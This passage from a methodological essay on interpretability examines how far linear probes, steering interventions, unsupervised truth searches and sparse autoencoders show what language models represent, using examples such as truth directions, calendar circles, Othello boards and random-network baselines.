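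The size of the push could also explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. In the 13B model, adding the "smaller" sentences to the "larger" ones improved the probe's accuracy on translations but cut the mass-mean effect from 0.71 to 0.26. The truth directions of the two sets are opposite in that model, so they largely cancel in the combined average and leave a short vector. The effect barely changed in the 70B model, where the two directions align.

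### The control that also worked

The last row of the table, for the control trained on probable and improbable text, complicates the interpretation of the results. In the 13B model, the control's mass-mean direction had an effect of 0.70 in making the model treat false statements as true, and 0.54 in making it treat true statements as false. In the 70B model, its false-to-true effect was 0.68, higher than that of three of the four mass-mean directions trained on true and false statements.

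Marks and Tegmark mention a possible reason, which is that truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations. The intervention may make the false translation look like probable text, which the model then labels TRUE. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would help test this, because the false statements there tend to be the probable ones. A truth direction should still push the labels the right way, while a probability direction should fail or push them the wrong way.

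The best truth directions still do better than the control, particularly from true to false. In the 13B model, the difference is large (0.97 against 0.54). The table therefore supports the claim that the model uses something along the truth direction beyond probability. But any direction that separates natural from unnatural text might have produced a good part of the effect, so a high normalised indirect effect on translations is not enough to identify the variable as truth.

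Ying and colleagues, whose probes covered several kinds of truth, found that directions specific to one kind steered their model more effectively than general ones. This makes sense if a general direction is a sum of specific ones. In the earlier example of a joint probe for facts and sycophancy, a push of length 1 along the joint direction (1, 1) moves a factual statement only 0.71 along the factual axis, and also moves it 0.71 along the sycophancy axis, which is irrelevant to it. The direction that works best for detecting truth across many kinds of statement may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles any one kind.

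### Which parts of the direction matter

A direction can also mix features that the model uses with others that only help the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a small preprint on one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and mainly on one layer. The prompts instructed the model to be deceptive when judging factual statements. The probe, the general truth direction from *Truth is Universal*, still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

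A sparse autoencoder had already divided the layer's activations into 16,384 features. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and, on a given input, a strength $f_i$. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features once by how closely $d_i$ aligns with the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in $f_i$ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though random rankings would share fewer than one on average.

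They then removed sets of features from the activation,

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features 1%. The model still answered either "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign of general breakdown.

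The difference was smaller in the repeats. Over five random samples, shared features flipped 10.5% of answers and probe-only features flipped 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. Shared features still flipped about 1.4 times as many answers in this held-out test, but that is a much weaker effect than the headline result.

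They had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, but this did not guarantee success, since features from the top of the second ranking alone flipped only 5.4% of answers. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. Much of what the probe read therefore had little influence on the model's answers.

Choosing features by activity as well as alignment narrows this gap. A feature contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the probe's score, so one that aligns well with the probe but is rarely active contributes little. The 16 features that Tiwari and colleagues chose this way flipped 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as the 16 best-aligned ones. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1%. The model seems to use some of what this probe reads, even though ranking features by alignment fails to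 show which ones matter.

The model may still be using something other than truth. Of the 90 answers that flipped in a sample of 800 statements, 86 changed from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that removing a signal for truth takes away evidence for "True". But removing a signal that only prepares the answer "True" would have the same effect. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, directly before the answer, where a probe could easily confuse the two signals.

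### How an intervention can mislead

The model may not normally use the direction, even when an intervention on it changes the output exactly as predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that arises when researchers replace only part of an activation. The replacement can activate a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, changing the output as if the feature itself had changed.

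Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary statements, although later layers would respond strongly to it. The third is again 1 or −1, and the model uses it. The output is

$$y = 2x_2 + x_3$$

so it is 1 for the true activation (1, 0, 1) and −1 for the false activation (−1, 0, −1).

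A probe along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives a positive score to every true statement and a negative score to every false one. If we replace the false activation's component along this direction with the true activation's component, we get (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, exactly as for a true statement. The probe and the intervention both succeed perfectly, even though the direction leaves out the third number, which is the only one the model normally uses. Erasing the direction is just as misleading, because it changes the output to 0 for both statements.

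Replacing the first two numbers separately does not change the output. With the first number from the true statement, the false activation becomes (1, 0, −1) and the output is still −1. Replacing the second number has no effect because it is 0 in both cases. Changing the activation along the direction changed the output only because the direction combines the first number, which carries information, with the second, which affects the output.

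Makelov and colleagues do not conclude that this kind of patching is useless for interpretability. A defender could add that almost any direction in a real network mixes parts that later layers use with parts they do not, so finding an unused part does not prove an illusion. In the example, the mass-mean direction is (2, 0, 2), and half of it is unused. Adding it to the false activation gives exactly the true one and leaves the dormant number unchanged.

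A difference of averages gives no weight to a number that is the same in both classes, and partial least squares gives none to one that never varies. This gives the results on truth and birth years some protection against dormant pathways. The danger is greater for methods that choose a direction by its effect on the output, because a dormant pathway can have a large effect when activated. Directions fitted to other data are also at risk. If the second number varied between probable and improbable text, a direction fitted to such text could change the labels of translations through a pathway that translations don't normally use. That would be another possible explanation for the awkward control.

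A model may use a variable even if an intervention on it fails. The model may have copies of the same information on other tokens, and later layers can compensate for a change in an earlier one. Heinzerling and Inui allowed for this by editing five neighbouring layers at once, on up to four tokens around the end of the name. They chose these settings after a search showed that they worked better than others.

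## Would a search without a chosen variable have found the same things?

Researchers who fit a probe to thousands of latitudes have already chosen which variable to look for. Dropping the labels might reduce confirmation risk, and researchers have tried this in two ways. Some still look for truth, but replace the labels with a logical property that truth must have. Others train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations on ordinary text, and only afterwards ask what its features represent.

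### Truth without labels

Burns and colleagues started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. They expected few other features inside a model to behave this way, so a direction that does might represent truth. In their method, contrast-consistent search, they wrote each yes–no question twice, as in "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". The two versions differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No".

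A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

$$L = \left[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, for consistency, is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, penalises a probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. For the question about Paris, some possible outputs have these losses:

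| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85 (yes) in the first row and 0.15 (no) in the second. The loss is the same for both, so training could produce a probe for either truth or falsehood. Burns and colleagues chose the reading with the higher accuracy on each test set, which required labels.

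They tested six models, all from 2022 or earlier, on ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and questions about a passage of text. Their method was 71.2% accurate, four points above the models' own calibrated answers. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

In another test, they put incorrectly answered questions at the start of each prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They took this as initial evidence that the method can recover knowledge that a model's output does not express. But they add in a footnote that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. The extra text may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unusual.

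### Any feature can pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency condition does not single out truth. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

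$$\left[\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,\right]^2 + \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

The first term is 0 because the bracket reduces to $h - h$, and the second is 0 because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always 0. This probe outputs no for "Is Paris in France?" because the question has 15 letters, and yes for "Is Paris in Japan?" because it has 14. Both answers are wrong, even though the loss is at its minimum of 0.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe on real activations could count letters, or that training would find one that does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In the first, they used prompts made of a film review followed by the answer "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and gave them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

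Without the extra words, contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods that also use no labels, principal components and clustering, classified the reviews well. With the extra words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The two simpler methods separated Banana from Shed instead. The results of contrast-consistent search depended on the probe's random starting weights, but it separated the two words perfectly from many of the 50 starting points.

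A direction that tracked only the last word would give both versions of a question the same probability and fail the consistency test. The activations must also contain some combination of the word and the answer. For example, a direction could give high values for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and low values for the other two pairings. This combination has nothing to do with the review, and a researcher would be unlikely to propose it as a variable.

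Real prompts don't end with "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural addition, the opinion of a character called Alice. They chose at random whether Alice thought a review was positive or negative. The methods without labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the researchers point out that the probe may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer. A model tuned to follow instructions was less affected, and they had to repeat Alice's view several times to get a similarly clear effect.

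One defence of the method is that Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, while Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their runs. But choosing the lowest loss helps only if truth has a lower loss than the alternatives, and the proof gives no reason to expect that.

If the loss doesn't pick out truth, much of the method's success must come from the data. Burns and colleagues had tried leaving out the consistency condition. They subtracted the activation of each "No" version from that of its "Yes" version, and used the largest principal component of the differences to answer the questions. Accuracy was 70.1%, only about a point lower than with the condition. Because they had written every question with two opposite answers, little besides truth varied within a pair. The researchers still built their guess into the search, through their choice of questions,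 prompts and loss instead of through labels.

Choosing a prompt is hard without labels. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues got better accuracy from Chinchilla's activations when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. They needed the correct answers to see that this prompt was better.

One possible reply is that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. The disagreement is about how many such features a model has, and neither group counted them.

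### Circles of days and months

Contrast-consistent search drops the labels but keeps the question of truth. A sparse autoencoder drops both. It learns its dictionary of features from a large number of activations $x$, often billions according to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), by solving

$$\min_{E,\,D} \; \sum_x \left( \lVert x - D f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0 \right), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(E x)$$

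The matrix $E$ computes how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, so $Df$ is the rewritten activation. The last term counts the active features, but in practice researchers use a smoother penalty that is easier to train with. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that this penalty encourages each active feature to correspond to a single understandable concept. Expecting this correspondence is also a guess, but it is about the form of the concepts rather than their content.

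In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used these dictionaries to look for structures that need more than one direction. They grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order in GPT-2, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

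Grouping the features was necessary because a sparse autoencoder tends to split a circle into separate features. Encoding the days of the week with two perpendicular axes would require two active features for most days, while a separate feature for each day requires only one at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The dictionary is therefore likely to contain many features around the circle, and someone who inspected them one by one might see only a feature for Monday and another for Tuesday.

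A hypothesis-first study could easily have missed the circle. An obvious approach is to number the days from 1 to 7 and fit a linear probe to those numbers. If the days lie evenly around a circle, the best such probe has an R-squared of 0.66, which seems respectable. But it would predict 3.0 for Monday, 1.8 for Tuesday and 2.2 for Wednesday, which puts Monday after Wednesday. A probe with two targets, the cosine and sine of the day's angle, would fit the days exactly.

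To find out whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right. The researchers then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and set everything else in it to the average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 weekday and 10 month problems right, about as many as it would get by guessing. A model can therefore also leave a feature found without labels unused, at least in a task that seems suited to it.

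For most of these interventions, Engels and colleagues fitted the circle with an ordinary probe, using labels. They also tried fitting it inside the plane that the autoencoder had found at layer 8 of Mistral. This worked slightly less well at that layer. After the edit, the new day's score exceeded the original day's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. When they applied the same two circles at layer 6, the average difference was 2.32 for the autoencoder's version, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect. The ordinary probe seems to have fitted details of one layer, and the search without labels found something more stable.

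### Places, truth and plain probes

Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested using sparse autoencoders to look for the reference points from which a model might build its map. But the same preference for few active features that splits a circle into separate days could also split a smooth map into separate regions. An autoencoder could represent a place in southern Norway with one feature for that region instead of two for latitude and longitude. Finding features for countries or regions would therefore be weak evidence that the model stores a list of places and not a map.

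The evidence on places is also less encouraging than the evidence on circles. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found that autoencoder features were worse than the model's own neurons at separating different kinds of geographical information. For truth, Tiwari and colleagues used an autoencoder to divide a truth direction into features, but a probe had found the direction first.

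Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoders with plain probes on 113 yes–no tasks, such as whether a place in New York is in Manhattan and whether an answer to a science question is correct. For each task, they selected the autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those features. The plain probes, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the activations directly.

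They imitated a researcher choosing between methods by picking the best method for each task on validation data and then scoring it on test data. With plenty of balanced training data in Gemma-2-9B, the autoencoder was picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. It also gave no overall advantage when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

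These averages show that features found without labels are not automatically closer to what a researcher wants to measure, but they don't show how the autoencoder did on Manhattan or science answers. The comparison also covers only variables that somebody had already named, where a plain probe has the advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

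*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) finds directions without labelled examples or a trained dictionary, though someone still has to write a list of countries. It takes the activation of the word "France", subtracts the average activation over all the country names, and uses the result as the direction for France. It then checks whether phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" lie along that direction. In Llama-3-8B, country names were more similar to descriptions of the right country than to descriptions of others in 91.5% of attention heads.

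### Naming a feature afterwards

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and describing what they have in common, or by having a language model do so. At this stage the researchers' expectations again influence what is found, because people recognise patterns they already have words for.

Engels and colleagues first picked out their circles by eye. They then scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how hard each was to break down into simpler parts. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The 25 other groups that scored above the months included few with an obvious interpretation. Engels and colleagues write that they don't know why they found so few interpretable structures, and that they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring ones. Days and months are easy to recognise on a plot, but a variable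 that has no familiar name or needs five dimensions could look like noise and be just as important to the model.

Naming features has practical value. Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the eight features most useful for detecting the phrase "living room", and another rank the descriptions by relevance. "Mentions of living rooms" came first, and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" came last. A probe using only the top feature did slightly better on altered prompts than one using all eight, with an AUROC 0.024 higher. The descriptions helped remove a spurious feature, but only because the researchers knew what the probe was supposed to detect.

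The dictionary also depends on researchers' choices of dictionary size, penalty strength, layer and text. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two runs on the same activations produce different features, at least some of those features reflect the search as well as the model.

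### A wrong guess about Othello

In the board game Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on the board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves. To find out whether the model represents the board, they probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty.

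Garg re-examined these probes using a text floor that used information about which player placed each disc but did not compute flips. The floor reached an accuracy of 0.80, compared with only 0.74 for the linear probe. On that evidence, the model might have represented nothing about the board beyond a partial record of who moved where.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then probed for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe reached 0.99, so the model already represented the effects of the flips linearly. The floor for this target is 0.81, and Garg calculates that the probe covers 92% of the possible improvement over it.

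The two sets of labels describe the same board, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $s$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

$$m = c \times s$$

is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". If the model represents $m$, a probe for colour has to multiply it by $s$, and a weighted sum can't multiply two variables. Any weight on $m$ that gives the right colour on black's turns gives the wrong one on white's. The probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones, which may explain why it scored well above the chance level of 0.46.

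The researchers' first guess, black and white, was natural for somebody watching the game, but "mine and theirs" better suits a model that has to predict the next move. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a model that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" can use one procedure on every turn.

A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher has framed the variable badly. A nonlinear probe is a useful check because it can do the multiplication. In Garg's analysis, a nonlinear probe covered 45% of the headroom for black and white. This suggests that the information was present, but it doesn't show how the model had arranged it.

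A linear probe can fail even with better framing, because a model may not store the information linearly. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output step. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Ordinary language models end in a linear step, so this may be less common in them.

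### What each approach can miss

Methods without labels tend to find whatever is most prominent in the data. With Banana or Shed added to the reviews, Chinchilla's activations still showed some separation between positive and negative reviews, but the difference between the two added words was more prominent. A probe with labels can pick up a fainter variable. The gap between 71.2% and 83.7% in Burns and colleagues' results is good evidence for this, because both figures come from test data. Farquhar and colleagues found tasks on which logistic regression succeeded and every method without labels was near chance, but they scored logistic regression on its own training data, where it could have memorised the answers.

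A bottom-up search can find an arrangement that nobody has proposed, such as days arranged in a circle when a researcher might have tested for a line. It is less clear that such a search would have helped the Othello study. An autoencoder might well have produced a feature for "this square is mine", but a researcher expecting features for black and white would have seen it respond to both colours and might have dismissed it as meaningless.

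The two approaches work best in sequence, as in the study of the calendar circles. A search without labels suggested that days lie on a circle. The researchers then turned this into a hypothesis about angles, fitted a probe, and changed the activations to see whether the model's answers changed. Modell's manifold probe is a compromise between the two approaches, because the researcher chooses only the topic, such as dates or places.

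## How much should a successful probe raise our confidence?

A successful probe supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the success would be less likely if rival hypotheses were true. For example, a latitude probe with an R-squared of 0.911 is weaker evidence that a model represents latitude than it looks. A model that represents only countries could have produced much the same score, since predicting the average position of each place's country already gives 0.96.

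Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $H$ be the hypothesis, $R$ a rival and $E$ the result of a test. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}$$

The fraction after the equals sign is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how far the result should shift the odds. In the table, $H$ is the hypothesis that the model represents latitude, and $R$ is the hypothesis that it represents only countries. All the probabilities are illustrative, and the values in the last column hold only if $H$ and $R$ are the only possibilities and start out equally likely.

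| Result | Probability under $H$ | Probability under $R$ | Likelihood ratio | Probability of $H$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good score on a random split | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Poor score on a random split | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Good score on held-out countries | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 80% |
| Poor score on held-out countries | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 20% |

A good score on a random split barely helps distinguish the two ideas. Ten such scores would raise the ratio to only 1.7 even if they were independent, and the same shortcut would probably work every time. A good score on held-out countries would raise the ratio to 4. The random split is still worth testing because a poor score would halve the odds.

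The answer also depends on which other hypotheses we consider. A model with features for larger regions, such as "in Europe", might pass the held-out test with a probability of 0.6. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, a pass raises the probability of the latitude hypothesis to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6), or 50%.

These calculations need a clear line between a good score and a poor one. Gurnee and Tegmark got an intermediate score on held-out countries. They called it clearly better than random, but a sceptic could call it a failure. Choosing a pass mark beforehand would have settled most of the disagreement over how to read the score.

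### The choices after the guess

The hypothesis "the model represents latitude" doesn't specify a layer, token, prompt, dataset filter, type of probe or score, so the researcher has to choose them. Trying several combinations and reporting the best one makes a good result more likely under every rival hypothesis, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

Suppose a model's activations contain nothing about truth, and we score a probe at each of 32 layers on the same 100 statements, half of them true. Each layer's accuracy is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$. If the layers' errors are independent, the best of the 32 will on average be about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean:

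$$0.50 + 2.07 \times 0.05 \approx 0.60$$

So a researcher who reports only the best layer would typically report 60% accuracy for a probe that detects nothing. The chance that at least one layer passes a 5% significance test is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. If the researcher can also choose among three tokens and four prompts, there are 384 combinations, and the best averages about 65% accuracy. More data reduces the problem, and with 10,000 statements the best of 32 layers averages only 51%.

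Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream, and this also reduces the inflation from picking the best layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this inflation for probes at twelve layers per model. The best layer's accuracy exceeded that of a layer chosen on separate words by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Inflation this small can't explain a good world map drawn from tens of thousands of place names.

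Choosing the best layer separately for each style of text can hide a failure to transfer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook style and tested them on the same kind of content in other styles. Outside textbook style, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 when the researchers picked the best layer for each style, and by 0.160 when they picked the layer using only textbook statements, as anyone without labelled examples of the new style would have to.

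Researchers still have good reason to test several layers. In tests on GPT-2 and BERT, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the last layer was never the best for detecting social bias in mixed data. The best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's, and its depth varied with the model and the kind of bias. Researchers can safely compare layers if they choose one without using the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set and chose the one with the highest score, or the earliest if several tied.

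Such a rule can still select a bad layer. For two of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues compared, their general validation rule selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, where the detectors were weak or near chance in most tests. For the main results, they instead used layers 22 and 36, which they chose with role-play data. This was fair to the detectors, but researchers who can override a rule still have some freedom to choose the layer, so it helps that they reported both sets of results.

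Other settings can matter more than the layer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares how well a probe and a 32-billion-parameter model could each locate an artificial signal planted in the model's activations. At one setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. At a setting selected to suit the model's own answers, the model reached 89.6%. A reader who saw only the first comparison might have concluded that the model can't report the signal. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the setting for their main analysis after seeing the results for every setting.

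### What the main studies fixed

The two best-known studies of maps and truth handled these choices as follows.

| Choice | Gurnee and Tegmark | Marks and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Plotted every layer, and used 60% depth for the main table | Chose it by patching before fitting probes |
| Token | Last token of the name | Chose it by patching |
| Prompt | Bare name, with results for several other prompts | Bare statement for probes, labelled examples for interventions |
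| Dataset filter | Places and works with at least 5,000 page views | Simple statements the models very likely understand |
| Type of probe | Linear and nonlinear, both reported | Three linear methods, all reported |
| Score | R-squared, rank correlation and proximity error | Accuracy and the effect of interventions |

Gurnee and Tegmark don't explain why they chose 60% depth. But they used the same relative depth for every model and dataset, and their plots show that scores had levelled off by that point, so another layer in the second half would have given similar results. The page-view filter limits their claim most, because it means the scores cover only fairly well-known places.

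Marks and Tegmark's choice of layer was less open to selection bias, because they based it on the layer's effect on the model's answers rather than on probe accuracy. They also report that their plots look much the same at any layer from early-middle to late-middle. For one plot, which compared statements with their negations, they switched to layer 12 and showed the other layers in an appendix. The choice of token mattered more. At the last word of a statement, the top principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so those ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

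They also compared their probes with simply prompting the model for an answer. They searched for the number of examples in the prompt that worked best, and then for the best particular examples. This search favoured prompting, which still did surprisingly poorly, so here the selection makes their comparison more convincing.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A researcher can sometimes measure, rather than guess, how likely a success is under a rival hypothesis by running the same analysis on a system for which the original hypothesis is false. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested.

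Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a similar check for language models. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, keeps the architecture, data and type of probe, and records the new probe's score. After repeating this for $B$ random networks, the researcher compares their scores $T_b$ with the trained network's score $T_{\text{obs}}$:

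$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Here # means "the number of" and $p$ is the *p-value*. A small p-value means that random networks rarely score as well as the trained one. If all 100 random networks score lower, $p$ is 1/101, just under 0.01. To allow for the choice of layer, the researcher can use the best layer of each random network as well as the best layer of the trained one, so that selection inflates both scores.

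A random network is a much harder baseline to beat than guessing because it preserves information about its input. Random layers scramble the vectors for "awful" and "delightful", but the two words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews.

Méloux and colleagues ran three tests, each using 100 random networks for comparison. In the first, they probed BERT for whether a film review was positive, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In the second, they probed BERT for parts of speech. The middle layers were the most accurate and the only ones to beat the random networks.

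The third test used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This time the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained vectors for individual tokens, and averaged the activations over all tokens in a name. The token vectors alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

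The standard deviation here measures how much the random networks differ from one another, so a gap of 25 standard deviations can still be small in R-squared. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, for example, the gap would be 0.05. The test shows that the trained layers of this small model add something to the map, and that its token vectors already contain a good part of it.

We can't assume this holds for larger models, since the layers of Llama-2 7B add far more to its token vectors. In the sentiment test, a thousand sentences may be too few to detect a modest advantage, and failing to beat a random network doesn't show that BERT has no information about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the token vectors and survives the random layers.

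What a successful probe shows also depends on the null it is compared with. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe found any relation, while randomising only the layers tests whether they add anything to the token vectors. The paper also lists rotating all the activations at random, but this would be useless for a ridge probe, because its weights can rotate to match and give exactly the same score. Random rotation suits claims about single neurons.

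None of these nulls helps distinguish latitude from the rival hypothesis at the start of this section, that the model represents only countries. A probe on a trained model that represented only countries would also beat a probe on a random network, so that result gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two hypotheses. A random network and a text floor both estimate what a probe could score without the model's learned computation. To rule out a different learned variable, we need a test that a probe would fail if the model represented only that variable.

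The paper seems to have no published reply so far, but Méloux and colleagues answer several likely objections in it. One is that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. They reply that many of these methods, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. Another is that an explanation is good if it is useful. They agree, but point out that a test of usefulness without a null can also give false positives. They exempt exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them.

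### A plan for the founding year of cities

Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Writing the plan before probing would help with both. Suppose the new guess is that a language model represents the year a city was founded. The sizes and cutoffs in this plan are illustrative.

| Item | Decision before any probing |
|---|---|
| Claim | The activations order cities by founding year better than other facts about them do, and the model uses this order in its answers |
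| Data | Cities founded between 1000 and 1900, where two reference works agree to within ten years |
| Settings | Bare name, last token, ridge regression, with the layer chosen by cross-validation on the training countries |
| Rivals | The model represents only the country, the location or the population, or the probe reads clues in the name |
| Text floor | The best prediction from the spelling of the name, and a second floor that adds coordinates and population |
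| Held-out block | One country at a time, scored by rank correlation between predicted and true years within that country |
| Random networks | The same procedure, including the choice of layer, on 100 networks with random layers |
| Intervention | Shift the activation along the year direction while the model answers "In what year was this city founded?" |

The rival explanations for a probe's success are plausible. Most American cities are younger than most Italian ones, so a probe that detects only the country would do well on a random split. It could not order the cities within a held-out country by age, so the plan scores that order rather than the average year. Location needs its own control because American cities tend to be younger further west. Names such as "Fort Worth" and "New Orleans" also hint at a period.

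The intervention changes the year instead of erasing it because a model may hold two copies of the same information. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Setting $A$ to 0 never changes the output, because $B$ still holds the input, but setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 does. For the cities, the plan also needs pushes of equal length in random directions, and a check that answers about population change less than answers about the founding year.

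The claim that the year is decodable fails if the average correlation within held-out countries is less than 0.1 above the higher of the two floors, or if any of the 100 random networks scores as high. The claim that the model uses the year fails if the year direction changes the answers no more than the random directions do, or changes answers about population just as much. The first claim could hold even if the second fails. If the researcher changes the layer rule, the list of countries or the 0.1 margin after seeing the scores, the study becomes exploratory, and the revised claim needs a test on new cities.
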